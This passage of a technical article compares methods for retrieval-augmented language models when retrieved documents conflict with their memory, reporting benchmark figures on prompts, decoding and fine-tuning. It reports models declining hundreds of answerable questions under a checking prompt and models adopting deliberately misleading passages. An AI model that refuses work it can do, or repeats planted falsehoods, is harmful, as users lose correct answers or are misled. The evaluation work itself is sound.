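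The results should include both OR and VM, with the number of cases behind each, because a percentage alone can hide how little evidence there is. Llama-3.1-70B corrected all 23 of its wrong answers about recent medical changes, but if the questions are independent, that result is still compatible with a true OR of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Better models give fewer wrong closed-book answers, which leaves fewer cases for measuring OR. If a model is wrong on 5% of 400 questions, only 20 cases count towards OR.

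Recent changes in medical advice make good test questions because models answering from memory are most often wrong about them, and retrieval is most likely to return outdated documents. A hospital testing a retrieval system should report these questions separately, because good results on established medicine could hide poor results on new advice in an overall average. It should also record whether each wrong answer matches the one the model gives without the document, comes from the document, or appears in neither.

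Evaluations should weight errors by the harm they could do. The table shows two hypothetical systems, each tested on 1,000 questions. Both answer 800 correctly from memory and receive a correct document 90% of the time. In this simplified example, correct documents never make a right answer wrong, and incorrect documents never correct a wrong answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from memory, still wrong with a correct document (OR) | 54 of 180 (30%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
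| Right from memory, wrong with an incorrect document (VM) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Wrong from memory, incorrect document | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All errors | 82 | 61 |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | 4 | 10 |

System B makes fewer errors than System A, but more of its errors are serious. If one serious error counts as much as ten minor ones, System A scores 118 and System B scores 151, so System A is safer. System B is safer if a serious error counts as less than 4.5 minor ones. Clinicians should agree on the weights before they see the results, and the hospital should publish the number of errors at each level of severity so that others can apply their own weights.

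## Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies for over-reliance make a model give more weight to the document. They can lower the over-reliance rate, but they may also raise the vulnerability rate, because the model follows wrong documents more readily. Many studies measure only one of these effects, and several count it as a success when a model repeats a false statement from an altered passage.

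### Prompts

Rewriting the instructions takes almost no effort, but it can make both failures worse at once. *FutureBench*, from November 2026, compares prompts across six models on 3,629 questions about news events. Each question comes with three passages of similar length, one that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer and one that is inconclusive.

The baseline prompt lets the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if the two conflict, tells it to give the answer it believes. The Verify prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is relevant, sufficient and consistent, and then either answer mainly from the passage or decline to answer. The table gives percentages for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs. One of the six models was unavailable for this part.

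| Model | True passage, correct: baseline | True passage, correct: Verify | False passage, adopted: baseline | False passage, adopted: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 74.8 |
| o4-mini | 85.8 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2 | 65.8 | 82.1 | 91.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 55.9 | 79.9 | 86.8 |

With true passages, GPT-5.1 lost 550 right answers under Verify, and in 536 of those cases it declined to answer. A consistency check can't catch a well-written false passage, and with false passages, most of the answers the model adopted replaced correct ones. Both failures could affect the same question. Under the baseline, o4-mini correctly named the America First Caucus as the group that two US politicians, Greene and Gosar, tried to form in 2021. Under Verify, it declined to answer when the passage gave that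 name, and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage gave that one instead.

Telling a model to prioritise the passage seems to do more harm than telling it to check the passage. On 902 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of false answers under the baseline prompt, 97.3% when told to prioritise the passage without checking it, and 95.6% under Verify, which includes both instructions. The prompts also differ in other wording, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two instructions.

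Another prompt warns the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells it to trust its own knowledge when the two conflict. On the older events, this prompt reduced how often GPT-5.1 adopted false answers from 42.7% to about 22% (calculated from the published rates for questions the model did and didn't know). Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in all five models.

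Despite that improvement, the instruction could also make models keep wrong answers they remember. *FutureBench* doesn't report true-passage accuracy separately for questions a model got wrong closed-book. GPT-5.1 had only 403 such questions, including those it declined to answer. A one-point drop in overall accuracy is about 18 questions, which would raise the failure rate in this group by 4.5 points if they all fell within it. On the newer events, where o4-mini could answer only 10% of questions from memory, the same prompt lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

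One kind of context-faithful prompt, the opinion-based prompt, presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks what the narrator would answer, so that the model's own beliefs seem irrelevant. In *ParamMute*, Huang and colleagues added an instruction to follow the passage and tested the combined prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using questions the model had consistently answered wrongly and passages with the right answer. Averaged over six question sets, the prompt reduced repetition of the old answer from 10.9% to 7.9%, but correct answers also fell from 63.4% to 55.6%, so counting only repeated errors would make the prompt look like an improvement.

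### Changing the probabilities

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the model chooses each token. The model computes its logits twice, with the document in the prompt and without it, and software combines them:

adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model answers as usual. In an example with invented logits, a model has the Tesla passage but still ranks "malaria" slightly above the correct answer. Setting a to 0.5 reverses the order.

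| Answer | With the passage | Without it | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria (wrong) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| Cholera (right) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45 |

The passage raised the logit for "cholera" and lowered the one for "malaria", and the formula amplifies both changes. The share of "cholera" in the two words' combined probability rises from 45% to 72%. Any value of a above about 0.09 would put it ahead. But the formula does not depend on which answer is true. If the remembered answer were right and the passage wrong, the same calculation would replace the right answer with the passage's error.

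Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*. It is meant for cases such as a model answering "two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, even though the text it was given lists three. When the answer in each passage was replaced with a different one, the method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, the model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on the question set with the original passages, lost up to three points of accuracy on those passages.

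Later tests showed a much larger drop in accuracy when the passage and memory agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, tested Llama-3-8B with a = 1. The share of answers that matched altered passages rose from 47.8% to 77.9%, but accuracy on TriviaQA, with genuine passages, fell from 85.7% to 40.2%. A newer model may already use the passage well, in which case a large adjustment overcorrects.

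AdaCAD therefore sets the value of a separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the passage. The divergence ranges from 0 if the probabilities are identical to 1 if they share no possible tokens. In the Tesla example, treating the two diseases as the only options, the model gives "malaria" 55% with the passage and 92% without it. The divergence is about 0.14, just enough to put "cholera" ahead. Where the probabilities agree, a is close to zero and the answer hardly changes. In the Llama-3-8B test, AdaCAD matched altered passages 62.3% of the time and scored 82.5% on TriviaQA, so it gave up about half the gain but avoided most of the loss.

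Other variants use different signals to set the strength. COIECD treats tokens differently when their probabilities suggest a conflict. *CoCoA* (2025) combines measures of divergence and of the model's certainty. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from the model's attention, and *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the approach to several documents that disagree.

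AdaCAD can amplify the influence of a false document because the size of a disagreement between the model's memory and the document doesn't show which is right. Pham and Tran examined 267 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer but received false facts. With normal decoding, the model usually declined to answer, and it gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of cases. The share of wrong answers rose to 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. When the facts were right, AdaCAD scored highest of the methods they tested.

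*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions on questions sorted by what each model knew. A memory counted as wrong only if the model failed on three wordings of the question. The paper also proposes Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), a method that can move towards memory as well as away from it. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct answer, for base models without instruction tuning.

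| Decoding method | Llama-3-8B: memory wrong, passage right | Llama-3-8B: memory right, passage wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: memory wrong, passage right | Qwen2.5-7B: memory right, passage wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 89.5 | 1.0 |
| Context-aware, a = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| CoCoA | 31.3 | 1.0 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 85.8 | 15.8 |

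Context-aware decoding did badly even on the errors it was designed to fix. Much of the damage was to the form of the answers. Llama answered "Sudan" and then kept copying from the passage. Qwen stopped too early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. The formula boosts any token that the passage makes even slightly more likely, including the one that ends the answer. Exact matching overstates the harm in the Sudan case, where a reader would still find the right answer, but not in the Greenland case, where the answer is wrong.

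ARR compares the model's highest probability with the passage to its highest without it. If the model is more certain with the passage, ARR strengthens the passage's effect, and otherwise it moves the model back towards its memory. This helps against false passages, although Llama still failed on two thirds of them. Jiang and colleagues report no loss on correct passages, but three of their four base models corrected fewer of their own errors with ARR, by 2 to 4 points. This can happen when the model is confident in a false memory. In the Tesla example, the model is 92% sure of "malaria" without the passage and only 55% sure with it, so ARR would move it further towards "malaria".

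All these methods need the model's logits, so they don't work with commercial services that return only text. They also require two sets of computations for every token.

### Training and switching off layers

Training can more reliably change whether a model uses its memory or the passage, but most methods teach it to follow the passage even when the passage is wrong. Counterfactual fine-tuning adds passages with altered answers to the training data and teaches the model to give those answers. One version, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), also teaches the model to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant. Context-DPO rewards answers that follow the passage. ParamMute switches off eight feed-forward layers and then trains the model to rely on passages.

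Huang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, the columns for true passages show averages over the same six question sets as above. The columns for altered passages show results on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, where the passage contains a deliberate falsehood. All figures are percentages.

| Method | True passage: correct | True passage: old error repeated | Altered passage: false answer adopted | Altered passage: original answer kept |
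|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 63.4 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 78.0 | 5.0 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 82.0 | 5.6 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 81.8 | 6.2 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 81.2 | 3.7 |

The paper treats adopting the false answer as an improvement because it measures faithfulness to the passage, but this harms a user who wants the truth. ParamMute raised the share of the model's real mistakes that were corrected by 6 points and the share of false answers adopted by 55 points. The two tests use different questions, so these changes aren't directly comparable, but a large gain on altered passages is poor evidence of a large gain on real errors.

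Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with passages provided most of the benefit. In ParamMute, the training alone brought correct answers to 69.5%. Switching off the layers as well added less than 0.1 percentage points, and its main effect was a slight drop in repeated errors. Switching off ten or more layers sharply reduced correct answers.

The training can also weaken memories that were right. Part of ParamMute's training uses this penalty, which applies only when it is above zero:

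penalty = margin − log P(answer with the passage) + log P(answer without it)

Suppose the margin is 1 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.8 without it. The penalty is about 0.88. Raising the probability with the passage to 1 would remove only 0.11 of that, so training can remove the rest only by making the model less able to answer from memory. If the probability with the passage stayed at 0.9, the probability without it would have to fall to 0.33 for the penalty to reach zero. After training, the model did give the right answer a far lower probability when it had no passage, which is a serious drawback for a system whose searches sometimes return nothing useful.

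*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* introduces ProbeRAG, which makes models follow the passage even more closely. It splits the passage into single statements, marks those that conflict with the model's memory, and trains the model to attend to them. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that exactly matched the altered answers rose from 49.0% to 91.7% with ProbeRAG, but fell to 38.1% with context-aware decoding. ProbeRAG was trained on other ConFiQA questions, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of passage.

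Knowledgeable-R1 instead trains the model to resist false passages by also rewarding correct closed-book answers when a passage is in the prompt. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* compares this with ordinary GRPO, using equal numbers of true and false passages in training. The table shows both failure rates for Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the published accuracies. The left pair of columns covers questions with several conflicting facts in the passage, and the right pair covers single-fact questions.

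| Method | Several facts: OR | Several facts: VM | Single fact: OR | Single fact: VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 40.3% | 80.3% | 34.8% | 71.5% |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 53.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 30.9% | 20.4% | 27.0% | 34.0% |

Both kinds of training used mixed passages and rewarded the true answer. Both lowered the two rates, so a remedy for one failure doesn't have to worsen the other. Compared with GRPO, Knowledgeable-R1 greatly reduced VM on the questions with several facts but raised OR by 3 points.

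On the questions with several facts, Knowledgeable-R1 was 1.9 points less accurate than GRPO when the passages were true and 17.6 points more accurate when they were false. It therefore gives more correct answers overall unless more than about 90% of the passages are true. Giving more weight during training to answers that used the passage closed the gap with GRPO on true passages and kept most of the resistance to false ones.

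Training a model to decline has a different drawback, the loss of some right answers. In *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, Kim and colleagues trained models on 4,000 pairs of questions and passages. One version always answered, and the other learned to decline when neither its memory nor the passage was enough. On TriviaQA, declining reduced Llama-2-7B's wrong answers from 27.6% to 10.6% of all replies, but right answers also fell, from 72.4% to 59.7%. The model lost roughly three right answers for every four wrong ones it avoided.

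### Choosing between the two answers

A system can also produce one answer from memory and another from the document, then choose between them. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, which introduced situated faithfulness, Huang, Chen and colleagues propose letting the model's confidence in its own answer determine how far it relies on the document. The model can estimate its own confidence or a rule can calculate it, but the method works only as well as that estimate.

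Pham and Tran argue in their October 2026 proposal that confidence isn't enough, because the right choice also depends on how often the documents are right. A method that always treats documents the same way does well only at some levels of document accuracy. On their measure of right answers minus wrong ones, a method that scores 70 with right documents and −65 with wrong ones averages 56.5 if 90% of documents are right and −31 if 25% are. If fewer than about 48% are right, it would do better to decline every question, which scores 0.

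Their system keeps both answers and asks the operator to state p:

1. The model writes down what it knows as short notes, in six separate runs, which show how consistently it states each fact.
2. A small network estimates how reliable each note is and adds wording such as a hedge to match.
3. The model reads the question, the document and the notes. It states what the document supports, what it knows itself and whether the two conflict.
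4. Another small program, the selector, gives each possible answer a probability, adjusts it for p, and accepts the best answer if its probability is above one half. Otherwise the system declines.

The adjustment takes the selector's odds for the document's answer, multiplies them by the odds that p implies, and divides by the odds in the selector's training data. A quarter of the training documents were right, so those odds are 1 to 3. If the selector gives the document's answer a probability of 40%, its odds are 2 to 3. For a well-kept collection with p = 90%, the adjustment multiplies these odds by 27, which raises the probability to 95%. For an unreliable collection with p = 10%, it divides them by 3, which lowers the probability to 18%, so the two systems can reasonably give different answers to the same question from the same document.

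On a test built from Wikidata facts, some of them deliberately altered or missing, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, while the best other method scored 29.4. When half the documents were right and half wrong, it beat the best alternative by 21 points, but the advantage disappeared as the share of right documents approached 100%. The researchers gave the system the true value of p for these mixtures, but an operator would have to estimate it.

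The system worked less well on unfamiliar material. On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents were altered, the selector gave answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer scored −9.5. On housing-law questions, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, while simply reading the document scored 11.4. Keeping a second answer doesn't help if the model rarely knows the right one. The system also took 5 to 6 seconds per question.

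### Following the document or finding the true answer

Researchers disagree about whether a model has failed when it repeats a false claim from a document it was given. Tests such as ConFiQA count the repetition as a success, while *FutureBench* and Pham and Tran count it as an error. The same remedy can therefore look excellent in one paper and harmful in another.

A model has good reasons to follow the document. The document may describe something newer than the model's training data, or private information the model could never have learned. A person also can't easily find out why a model distrusted a document. Kim and colleagues assume that supplied text is always factual and argue that following it is more likely to give users what they want.

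The assumption that retrieved text is correct often fails on the open web. Pham and Tran cite a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Both answers faithfully repeated web pages, one a forum joke and the other satire, so a test that rewards faithfulness would have given them full marks.

Whether a model should follow a supplied document over what it learned in training depends partly on the question. A contract determines its own notice period, even if its terms are unusual, but a misprinted leaflet doesn't change a drug's maximum safe dose. Altered passages are therefore a fair test for questions about what a document says, but a misleading one for questions about facts that the document only reports.

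For contracts, company manuals and other maintained collections, simply telling the model to answer from the document is a sensible first step, because strong models already correct most of their mistakes when they have the right text. If a smaller open model still repeats old errors, fine-tuning it on questions with genuine passages is a better next step than context-aware decoding, which can damage answers the model already gets right. AdaCAD is a gentler option than context-aware decoding when retraining is impossible and the documents are nearly always right.

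Systems that search the open web need some resistance to false text. A warning about misleading passages is easy to add and worked well for older events, but telling a model to trust its memory makes little sense for events after its training. A developer who can train the model should mix true and false passages and reward the true answer, as Knowledgeable-R1 does. For agents that reason over many steps, asking for the final answer in a separate call, with the newest evidence last, can keep an old conclusion from carrying over into that answer.

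In medicine, either kind of error can hurt someone, so when the two answers conflict, it makes more sense to show a clinician both, with the document's source and date, than to let the software choose silently. If the software must choose, the hospital should first have clinicians check a random sample of the documents it retrieves. If 160 of 200 are correct and current, that suggests setting p near 80%. The hospital should estimate p separately for treatments that have changed recently.
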